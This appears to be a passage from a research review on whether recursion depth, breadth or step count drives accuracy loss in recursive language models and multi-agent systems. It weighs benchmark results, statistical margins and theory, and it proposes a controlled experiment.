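| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus, 0 → 3 | 150 | +4.0 | ±7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA, 0 → 3 | 50 | −22.0 | ±19 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG, 1 → 2 | 50 | −22.0 | ±18 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG, 1 → 3 | 50 | −16.0 | ±19 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus, 1 → 2 | 150 | +23.3 | ±11 |

Five of these seven differences exceed their margins, four only narrowly. The full results allow 48 comparisons between depths, and two or three would exceed their margins by chance even if depth had no effect. Only Qwen3-Coder's gain on BrowseComp-Plus is large enough to remain significant after correcting for that many comparisons. The margins are probably somewhat too wide, because the same questions were used at every depth and answers about pairs could earn partial credit. GPT-5's score on the pairs also rose at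 every level, which makes its gain more believable than a single jump would be.

A rerun suggests that much of the remaining variation is noise. Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, repeated the comparison between depths 0 and 1 with the same models on three of the benchmarks:

| Effect of allowing sub-calls | Original | Rerun |
|---|---:|---:|
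| GPT-5, CodeQA | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | +3.3 | −3.7 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | +20.0 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | −10.0 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | +4.5 | +6.6 |

The effect changed direction in four of the six cases. OOLONG was the only one of the three benchmarks on which sub-calls helped both models in both studies. It is also the only one in which a model must interpret nearly every line.

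Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion is not the main source of the system's gains. They had the model make eight attempts without sub-calls and then choose one, based on agreement between the attempts, the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. With GPT-5, this scored 94.6% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 86.0% for a single attempt at depth 1 and 89.7% for a single attempt without sub-calls. Both comparisons favour their method because it gets eight runs instead of one.

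### Syntax errors in deeper calls

Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's losses at greater depths to faulty code. At depth 1, only the root has to write code, and its sub-calls answer in plain text. At depth 2, the sub-calls may have to write working programs too. Suppose that each session has a 5% chance of failing because of bad code. A root with plain-text sub-calls would avoid such failures 95% of the time, but a root that depends on ten further sessions would avoid them only 57% of the time (0.95¹¹).

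Qwen3-Coder wrote code with syntax errors much more often than GPT-5, even in runs that ended with the right answer, but Zhang and colleagues counted these errors only in depth-1 runs, so they did not observe errors spreading through deeper calls. Their explanation also does not account for the gain on BrowseComp-Plus. They say deeper recursion makes Qwen3-Coder worse on average, and the mean of its four scores does fall, from 43.0 at depth 1 to 41.5 at depth 3. But if every question counts equally, its score rises from 46% to 54%, because BrowseComp-Plus has more than half of the questions.

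Errors in returning an answer may matter as much as errors in syntax. In the example with the 131 users, Qwen3-Coder had the full list of pairs in a variable, but the system did not accept the model's attempt to return it. The model then repeated the work five times and wrote out a different, incorrect answer by hand. In a separate set of Qwen3-Coder runs, collected as training data, 16% of turns misused the command for giving a final answer. At depth 2 every nested session has to use that command correctly, not just the root as at depth 1.

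### A reproduction at depth 2

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, on OOLONG and on a simple retrieval task, finding a number hidden in a long unrelated text. Each score comes from one run of 20 questions:

| Model and task | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek v3.2, retrieval | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Kimi K2, retrieval | 100% | 90% | 90% |
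| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

Wang concludes that a second level of recursion makes models "overthink" and considers the effects large enough to be robust, but none of the differences between depths 1 and 2 is larger than sampling error. For DeepSeek on OOLONG, the difference is 8.4 points and the margin is about ±30. DeepSeek's drop from 100% to 70% on retrieval is statistically significant. Six questions went from right to wrong and none the other way, which would happen only about 3% of the time if both methods were equally good. However, that drop combines the effect of the system itself with the effect of the second level.

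The leap from 0% to 42.1% is also misleading. Wang found that DeepSeek scored 0% because it had found the answers but written long explanations instead of the required short form, so the scoring program gave it no credit. The improvement at depth 1 may therefore be mostly in formatting.

Formatting also lowered some of the recursive scores. Kimi often returned a line of Python that would have printed the answer, instead of the answer itself. One of the more serious failures came in a depth-2 retrieval run. When asked for the "magic numbers" mentioned in the text, DeepSeek gave the ones from nuclear physics, apparently from memory and without looking at the text.

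Recursion makes the model much slower. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds per retrieval question by itself, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. It used fewer tokens at depth 2 than at depth 1 (about 20,000 compared with 25,000), so the extra time did not come from writing more. Wang blames repeated sub-calls that re-check answers the model already has. Running independent sub-calls at the same time, which the original implementation did not do, would avoid part of the delay.

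### Accuracy and input length

How fast accuracy falls with input length depends on how many items the task needs. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5 alone with the depth-1 system on inputs from about 8,000 to one million tokens:

- **Constant.** Simple retrieval needs one item, however long the text is. GPT-5 alone copes well with this.
- **Linear.** OOLONG needs nearly every line, so doubling the input doubles the number of items. GPT-5's accuracy falls as the input grows.
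- **Quadratic.** OOLONG-Pairs needs nearly every pair of lines, so doubling the input quadruples the number of items. A list of 787 lines has about 309,000 pairs. GPT-5's accuracy falls at much shorter lengths than on OOLONG.

The recursive system also became less accurate as inputs grew, but more slowly, and beyond about 16,000 tokens it consistently did better than GPT-5 alone. It scored 56.0 to GPT-5's 44.0 on OOLONG at 131,000 tokens, and 58.0 to 0.1 on the pairs task at only 32,000 tokens. Each sub-call processes a short slice of the input, however long the whole is, and code does the counting and pairing.

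Alizadeh and colleagues found that the advantage begins at longer inputs. They tested OOLONG at lengths from 1,000 to four million tokens, and every category of the benchmark that includes CodeQA. Below 131,000 tokens, the depth-1 system often did worse than the same model reading the text directly. It was most useful for code and structured data, where a program can find the relevant part, and less useful for documents and dialogues, where the meaning is spread throughout. Wang's OOLONG questions had at most 65,536 tokens, which may be why Kimi did better without recursion.

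Accuracy can fall severely when a task doesn't suit the system. *DAR* (2026) tested models on applying written rules to cases. GPT-5.1's accuracy on airline rules fell from 86.3% with a direct prompt to 12.5% in a Recursive Language Model set-up, and its accuracy on numerical questions about a set of rules called SARA fell from 69.2% to 11.4%. On the two-choice version of the SARA questions, accuracy fell only from 70.0% to 68.3%, though lucky guesses may hide much of the loss.

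### What deep recursion can do in theory

Mathematical results favour depth much more clearly than these experiments do. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, analysed a model that can pause, pass a subproblem to a fresh copy of itself, and continue with only the copy's answer. Each copy can hold at most about S tokens, including the original input. They established which problems such a model can solve:

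| Recursion allowed | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| None | All those that take at most about S steps, and none that need more than about S² |
| A fixed number of levels | Those that need at most about S units of memory, however long they take |
| Unlimited | Those that take a number of steps exponential in S |

The proof of the last result simulates a computer. A call can work out what the computer's memory holds at position i after step t from the contents of a few positions after step t − 1, which it can get from further calls. Each call has to hold the input and the numbers i and t, and even a trillion takes only 13 digits to write. But the recursion can be as deep as the computation is long, and without stored answers, the number of calls multiplies from level to level.

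Every problem in the middle row is also in the last one, because a computer with S units of memory can pass through at most exponentially many states before repeating one. Researchers widely believe that unlimited recursion can solve more problems than a fixed number of levels, but nobody has proved this because it depends on an open question in complexity theory.

These theorems establish whether some set of weights would let a model solve the problem without mistakes, not how often a trained model will succeed. Raising the depth limit can't reduce this theoretical capacity, because the model doesn't have to use the extra levels, but it can reduce reliability, because each level it uses adds calls that may fail. With 99.99% accuracy per call, a chain of 10,000 nested calls would be free of errors only 37% of the time, and the simulation in the proof may need far more calls.

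The experiments with depths 1 to 3 don't test the theorems, because all three are fixed depths and so belong in the same row. In Recursive Language Models, unlike in the analysed model, code at depth 1 can also keep a list of unfinished subproblems in a Python variable and work through it with ordinary sub-calls. The variable can be any size and isn't subject to the limit S, so a depth-1 system can imitate a deeper one. This is probably why *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) describes depth 1 as no less expressive than greater depths.

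Yang, Srebro and Li also trained a small transformer to search 4 × 4 Go positions by calling itself. It reproduced the full search correctly for 91.8% of new positions like those in training, compared with 73.4% for a model that wrote everything in one context. On positions that needed longer searches, the recursive model's accuracy fell to 38.5% and the single-context model's to 1.0%. The recursive method can express the longer searches as well as the short ones, so its accuracy fell because the model was less reliable on them.

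### Models trained to recurse

Most of the models discussed so far had no training in recursion, and results since May 2026 suggest that such training makes a large difference. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty et al., 2026) trained a model by rewarding it at every node of the tree for solving that node's task. One test was a crafting game in which making an item requires first making its ingredients, which have ingredients of their own. Training used items four to six levels deep, and testing used items seven to nine levels deep. The recursive model succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 20% for a model trained without recursion, even though the whole task fit in that model's context.

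The model also learned how much depth to use. In the crafting game, it went up to ten levels deep, although training had capped it at six. On questions about long game transcripts, it could use two levels, but nearly all its successful runs used one, since a single split into chunks is enough for that task. Its average score on these questions fell from 0.454 at 55,000 tokens to 0.249 at 175,000, while the model without recursion fell from 0.351 to 0.129. These experiments compare recursion with no recursion, so they don't show what each extra level contributes.

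Trained recursion seems to stay accurate on deeper problems partly because each call is isolated from the others. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to evaluate nested expressions. One version was given only the current subproblem, and the other was given everything written so far. Both were nearly perfect on expressions like those in training, which had up to ten levels of nested calls. On deeper expressions, the isolated version stayed accurate while the other steadily got worse. When the written calculation was three to five times longer than any in training, the isolated version got 92.4% right and the other 10.1%. The isolated version's accuracy dropped clearly, to 76.4%, only when the calculation was more than five times the training length. At that length, some individual subproblems were also longer than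 any in its training.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab provide the best statistical evidence on depth in a full-sized system. They trained a Recursive Language Model called RLM-27B, based on the open model Qwen3.8-27B, and gave both models sequences of four tasks in which each correct answer unlocked the next task. The models had two attempts at each task. The table gives the share of 2,000 sequences completed, with margins of error of at most 2.2 points:

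| Model | No instruction to recurse | Hint to recurse | Trained to recurse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.3% | 12.4% | 9.9% |
| RLM-27B | 55.2% | 47.2% | 77.5% |

By default, the models worked through all four tasks in one session. RLM-27B had solved the same tasks 97.5% of the time when given each one separately, so if its successes were independent, it would solve all four at least 90% of the time. It did so 55.2% of the time. The 90% baseline is somewhat too high because the researchers chose tasks that RLM-27B had solved. Merely suggesting recursion in the prompt made both models worse. After training, RLM-27B solved one task and passed the rest to a fresh copy of itself, down to depth 3, and its success rate rose to 77.5%.

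The same training did not help Qwen3.8-27B, which had solved only 57.7% of the individual tasks. A fresh context removes earlier work from view, but it can't make up for low node accuracy. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) adds that splitting a task, solving the pieces and judging the results each need their own training signal, so a model that has learned to delegate may still be poor at checking the results.

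## Separating depth from breadth and from the number of steps

When accuracy falls as a tree gets deeper, depth is only one of several possible causes. Deeper trees usually have more nodes and take more text, as in the ProloNg deduction problems. Average parallelism, a measure of breadth, also tends to rise with problem size. To isolate the effect of depth, researchers have to vary it while holding these other factors fixed.

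### Programs of equal length and different depth

Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, made an early attempt at this. Their models read short Python programs that set variables to true or false, and had to predict the value printed at the end. Here are two programs of this kind, each with four assignments:

```
Program 1        Program 2
a = True         a = True
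b = not a        b = False
c = not b        c = True
d = not c        d = a and b
print(d)         print(d)
```

Both programs print False. In Program 1, d depends on c, c on b, and b on a, so the longest chain of dependencies leading to d has three links. In Program 2, that chain has one link, and c has no effect on the answer.

Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a 255-million-parameter version of Google's LaMDA to give the answer immediately, training it on programs with up to 15 operations. They then tested it on programs with 20. For chains of the same length, accuracy was roughly the same on the longer programs as on the shorter ones. During training, the model also learned programs with short chains first, even when the programs were long.

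The test separates depth from program length better than from the number of necessary steps, because the programs could contain lines like the one for c, which make a program longer without adding to the tree behind its answer. The result also comes from only one small model from 2022, on a task where a guess is right half the time.

In a companion test, the models had to tell whether a 30-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. After training on strings with 10 to 20 ones, the model was perfect on that range and no better than chance outside it. Harder problems usually come with longer inputs, but here every string was the same length, so input length can't explain the failure.

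Depth may matter so much for immediate answers because a transformer can compute many values at once, but only after it has their inputs. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a model that repeats its layers can evaluate a computation graph in as many loops as the graph has levels, while a model that writes out its reasoning works through the nodes one by one, so its number of steps grows with the size of the graph. We therefore expect depth to limit immediate answers, and the number of nodes to matter more when a model writes out its steps.

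*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on problems of different depths. On a mathematics benchmark, the model got 45.5% of the shallowest problems and 15.4% of the deepest right without written reasoning. With written reasoning, accuracy stayed between 82% and 88%. Depth in this benchmark meant the number of equations, which reflects the number of steps as much as the number of levels. On programming tasks, depth meant how deeply the code was nested. As nesting increased, accuracy without written reasoning fell from 28.6% to 17.7% and then to zero. With written reasoning, it was 95.2%, 83.2% and 86.2%.

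### What the root needs from its children

The accuracy lost to breadth depends on how many branches the answer relies on. The earlier example, a tree with branching factor 3, depth 4 and a node accuracy of 0.99, has 81 leaves.

If every node needs correct answers from all its children, the independence baseline applies, and root accuracy is about 30%. An example is a question about whether someone meets every condition for a permit.

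Suppose the leaves are 81 chapters of a book, and only one gives the birthplace we are looking for. If the other branches reliably return "not found", only the nodes on the path from that chapter to the root matter. Including both ends, there are d + 1 = 5 of them, so root accuracy is 0.99⁵, or about 95%.

Many questions fall in between. If each node needs m of its children, the number of nodes that must be right is 1 + m + m² + … + mᵈ:

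| Children each node needs | Nodes that must be right | Root accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 | 95% |
| 2 | 31 | 73% |
| 3 | 121 | 30% |

The 95% assumes that the empty branches never send up a false answer. Each of the four nodes above the correct leaf has two other branches, so there are eight chances for one to do so. In general there are d(b − 1) such branches. If each produces a false answer with probability f, and any false answer ruins the result, root accuracy is

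aᵈ⁺¹ × (1 − f)^(d(b − 1)).

With f = 5%, that is 63% instead of 95%. Breadth is therefore harmless in a search only if the model is good at recognising when a passage does not contain the answer. This also helps explain why, in the tests of recursive models, performance on long inputs fell much less for simple retrieval than for tasks that needed every line or every pair of lines.

A model can also search from the top down, choosing one branch at each level. More branches make each choice harder. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) trained transformers on such tasks and found the fewest errors when every level had the same number of branches. For 64 possible answers, this would favour a three-level tree with four branches at each level over one with two branches at two levels and 16 at the other.

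When the root collects findings and can do without some of them, depth and breadth separate neatly. In the model by He, a summary of b items keeps each of them with probability Cb^(−δ), where C is the chance of keeping an item that arrives alone and δ measures how much crowding hurts. With N findings and k levels of summaries, the share that reaches the root is

(Cb^(−δ))ᵏ = CᵏN^(−δ),

because bᵏ = N. The loss from crowding is the same for every shape, since a deep tree suffers a little of it many times and a flat tree suffers all of it at once. Each extra level, however, costs another factor of C. With He's estimates of 0.571 for C and 0.34 for δ, about 10 of 81 findings would survive one level of summaries, 6 would survive two and 2 would survive four. The two constants come from different measurements, one of a single search step and one of a whole research session, so the ranking is more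 reliable than the numbers.

### Experiments that vary both

*SPARTA* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison of depth and breadth. It generates questions about basketball, films and hospital records from nested database queries, which form trees. A wide question might ask for players who meet three conditions, each requiring its own lookup. A deep question might ask for players on the team whose arena is in the city where a certain award winner was born, so that each lookup needs the result of the previous one.

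The simplest tree has an outer query and one inner query. Park and colleagues added two more inner queries, either side by side or nested inside one another. The paper gives the size of the resulting trees as four edges, but the shapes it lists fit four queries joined by three edges. Either way, the wide and deep trees are the same size, and the independence baseline would predict equal losses. Two systems built on OpenAI models, HProPro and ODYSSEY, lost far more from depth:

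| Two queries added to the simplest tree | HProPro, change in F1 | ODYSSEY, change in F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Side by side (depth 1, breadth 3) | −25.2% | −27.5% |
| Nested (depth 3, breadth 1) | −47.2% | −49.9% |

Each query added side by side reduced F1 to about 86% of its previous value, and each nested query reduced it to about 72%. F1 gives partial credit for incomplete answers.

Depth may not explain all of the difference. HProPro's F1 score also differed by query type: it was 40.0 on questions with plain nesting but 25.6 on those in which the inner query both refers back to the outer one and calculates a total or average. If the deep questions included more of the harder types, the comparison would overstate the effect of depth. Partial credit could also favour wide questions, because a system that gets one of three conditions wrong may still return some of the right players.

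Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured how much training depth and breadth each require. Each problem lists facts and rules about invented properties, then gives several candidate conclusions, exactly one of which follows from those facts and rules. Depth is the number of levels in each proof, and the number of candidates serves as the measure of breadth. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning until it got 90% of new problems right, and counted the training steps this took.

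In the richest logic tested, which has "and", "or", "not" and rules about everyone, the number of training steps grew as depth to the power of 2.60. At depth 8, it grew as the number of candidates to the power of 1.41. Doubling the depth therefore took about 6.1 times as much training, and doubling the number of candidates took about 2.7 times as much. By the fitted curves, doubling the depth made the prompt only about 1.7 times as long.

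In the simplest logic, where every rule has a single condition, the exponent for depth was 1.05, even with proofs up to 96 levels deep. The resources required therefore grew almost in proportion to depth. They grew faster when the steps involved several conditions or alternatives. Adding candidates is a mild form of breadth, because each has a separate proof and the model never has to combine them.

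Depth can cause failures even without breadth. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, asked models to find paths through networks. They varied the number of branches at the start from 2 to 16 and, separately, the number of steps the model had to look ahead from 2 to 800. On an older benchmark that required looking fewer than two steps ahead on average, OpenAI's o3-mini had found 99% of the paths and DeepSeek-R1 96%. On the new problems, accuracy dropped abruptly as the number of steps grew, including on long chains with no branches, where the model only had to follow each link to the next.

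But in a chain, depth and the number of steps are the same. *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?* (2025) doesn't separate them either. It tested proofs 4 to 28 levels deep while keeping the width of the expressions fixed. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model remained reasonably accurate up to depth 13. The fixed width rules out breadth as the cause of the decline in accuracy, but it doesn't rule out the number of steps.

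*R-Horizon* (2025) offers a hint about which of these two matters. It linked competition mathematics problems into chains by making a number in each problem depend on the previous answer, and counted a chain as correct only if every answer was right. The last column is the baseline for five problems, calculated from the accuracy on one:

| Model and competition | One problem | Chain of five | Baseline for five |
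|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 24.6% | 51% |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking version, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 29.2% | 67% |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking version, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 69.2% | 72% |

Qwen3 fell 38 points short of the baseline on one competition but only 3 on the other, though both linked five problems, so linking that many is not enough to cause a large shortfall. Most errors occurred within individual problems, and relatively few in carrying an answer to the next one. Models also often stopped after answering only some of the problems. The total amount of work in one response therefore seems to have done more harm than the dependencies between problems.

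### Chains, stars and meshes of agents

Studies of cooperating AI agents compare similar shapes. In a chain, each agent hands its result to the next. In a star, several agents report to one coordinator. In a mesh, every agent reads the others' work.

In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), agents tracked a number that changed according to a rule. Their total error over a run was 1.77 times as large in a chain as in a star, and 1.69 times as large as in a mesh. The paper predicts a ratio of √k when k agents estimate the same value and their independent errors average out, or 2 for four agents. Breadth helped because several agents did the same step, whereas the branches of a decomposition tree normally do different work.

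*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) derives how far such averaging can go. Let v be the expected squared error of one agent and s the error that each handover adds. A chain with L handovers and no new evidence along the way has an expected squared error of

v + Ls.

The squared error grows steadily with depth. In a large star, the independent parts of the agents' errors cancel but the shared parts remain, so the squared error levels off at ρv, where v is the squared error of one agent and ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. If ρ is 0.5, even a thousand agents can't reduce the squared error below half that of one agent.

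The ranking of topologies reverses when one agent is made to introduce an error. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) took 500 questions that a team had answered correctly, instructed one agent to give a wrong answer, and counted how often the team's answer became wrong. The effect was greatest when every agent could read every other agent. Cutting the connections down to a chain, with the same number of agents, reduced the effect by up to 19%.

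*From Spark to Fire* (2026) gives a condition for when an error spreads faster than agents correct it:

βρ(A) > δ.

Here β is the rate at which an error passes along a connection, δ is the rate of correction, and ρ(A), the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, measures how densely the agents are connected. (These ρ and δ are unrelated to the earlier ones.) For six agents with two-way connections, ρ(A) is 5 in a mesh, 2.2 in a star and 1.8 in a chain. If β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3, an error would spread in the mesh and die out in the other two. Agents in a chain have little chance to average out random errors, but a single bad answer also has fewer routes to spread along.

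When agents divide the work instead of repeating it, greater breadth makes failure more likely. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models n agents with separate subtasks, each wrong with probability p, where any error that reaches the final output makes it wrong. The team fails at most n times as often as one agent. With ten agents and p = 1%, it fails 9.6 times as often if no errors are caught, and about 2.5 times as often if a coordinator catches three quarters of them.

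Measured increases are much smaller. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), teams had about 1.1 to 1.3 times the error rate of a single agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* quotes factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents with a coordinator, but these seem to come from a second measure in the first study, which estimates the extra work caused by poor coordination. A team could have 17.2 times the error rate of a single agent only if the single agent failed less than 6% of the time.

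### Other causes that grow with depth

Even when breadth stays fixed, several other things can make a deep question harder.

The input may be longer, although in the ProloNg tests this accounted for less than half of the decline.

Deep problems may also need more output than the test allows. Wang and colleagues limited responses to 8,192 tokens in training, but raised the limit to 32,768 when they tested models on proofs much deeper than those in the training data. With the lower limit, many responses would have been cut off before reaching an answer, which would have looked like a failure of reasoning. A higher limit doesn't prevent a model from stopping too early, as happened in *R-Horizon*.

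The type of task may change with depth, and it can affect accuracy more than depth does. For example, the models Chapra and colleagues tested failed much sooner on alliances than on other tasks. A benchmark whose deepest questions were about alliances would greatly exaggerate the effect of depth. Comparing scores on different tasks has the same problem. *Physics of Language Models* uses one synthetic task for depth and another for breadth, so a lower score on one could reflect the task itself rather than depth or breadth.

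Failure to find the necessary facts is another possible cause. HProPro with GPT-5 had an F1 score of 40.4 when Park and colleagues supplied the right tables and passages, but 22.6 when the system had to find them. The system has more chances to miss a table when a question draws on four tables than when it draws on two, whatever the shape of the decomposition tree.

Researchers can exclude questions that rely on facts the model doesn't know, but few deep questions may then remain. In the test with historical dates, only 11 eight-fact questions were left. Qwen3 failed all of them, but with so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate extends down to about 72%. The remaining questions may also be unusual, since an eight-fact question is kept only if the model knows all eight facts well.

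### A controlled comparison

A better experiment would use the same number of nodes in three shapes. With 31 nodes, the independence baseline predicts:

| Shape | Depth | Leaves | Every node needed | One leaf needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chain | 30 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| Binary tree | 4 | 16 | 73% | 95% |
| Flat tree | 1 | 30 | 73% | 98% |

(Node accuracy is 0.99 throughout, and in the last column the other branches reliably return nothing.)

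The work at each node also has to be the same in every tree shape. One way to do this is to give each node its own digit and each link a random table that replaces every digit from 0 to 9 with a different one. To find a node's value, the model looks up each child's value in the table for that link, adds the results to the node's own digit, and keeps the last digit of the sum. For example, suppose a node has the digit 5 and one child, whose value is 4. If the table turns 4 into 7, the sum is 12 and the node's value is 2.

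Every shape then requires exactly 30 lookups and 30 additions. Because the tables differ, the model can't add up all the digits in any order, as it could in a plain sum. A single wrong value always makes its parent wrong, so the root can be right after an error only if at least one other error happens to cancel it. A random guess at the root is right 10% of the time in every shape.

The prompt would list the nodes and links in random order, one per line, so that the three versions have almost the same length. The problems need no outside facts, so researchers wouldn't have to discard any. They should set the output limit far above what 30 short calculations take, and report how often the model reaches the limit or stops early.

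If only the number of steps matters, all three shapes should have the same accuracy. The chain should have the lowest accuracy if depth does additional harm, and the flat tree should if breadth does. With 1,000 problems per shape and accuracies near 73%, the margin of error for a difference between two shapes would be about four percentage points. Repeating the test with 7, 15 and 63 nodes would show whether any difference grows with the number of nodes.

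Researchers should run the comparison with immediate answers, with written steps and as a pipeline of separate calls, because the results could differ. Immediate answers will probably be least accurate on the chain, because the model can only compute its values one after another. In a pipeline, the flat tree may do worst, because a single call must do all 30 lookups and additions at the root. Measuring node accuracy separately would show whether such a wide step is itself less reliable or only receives wrong values from the nodes below it.
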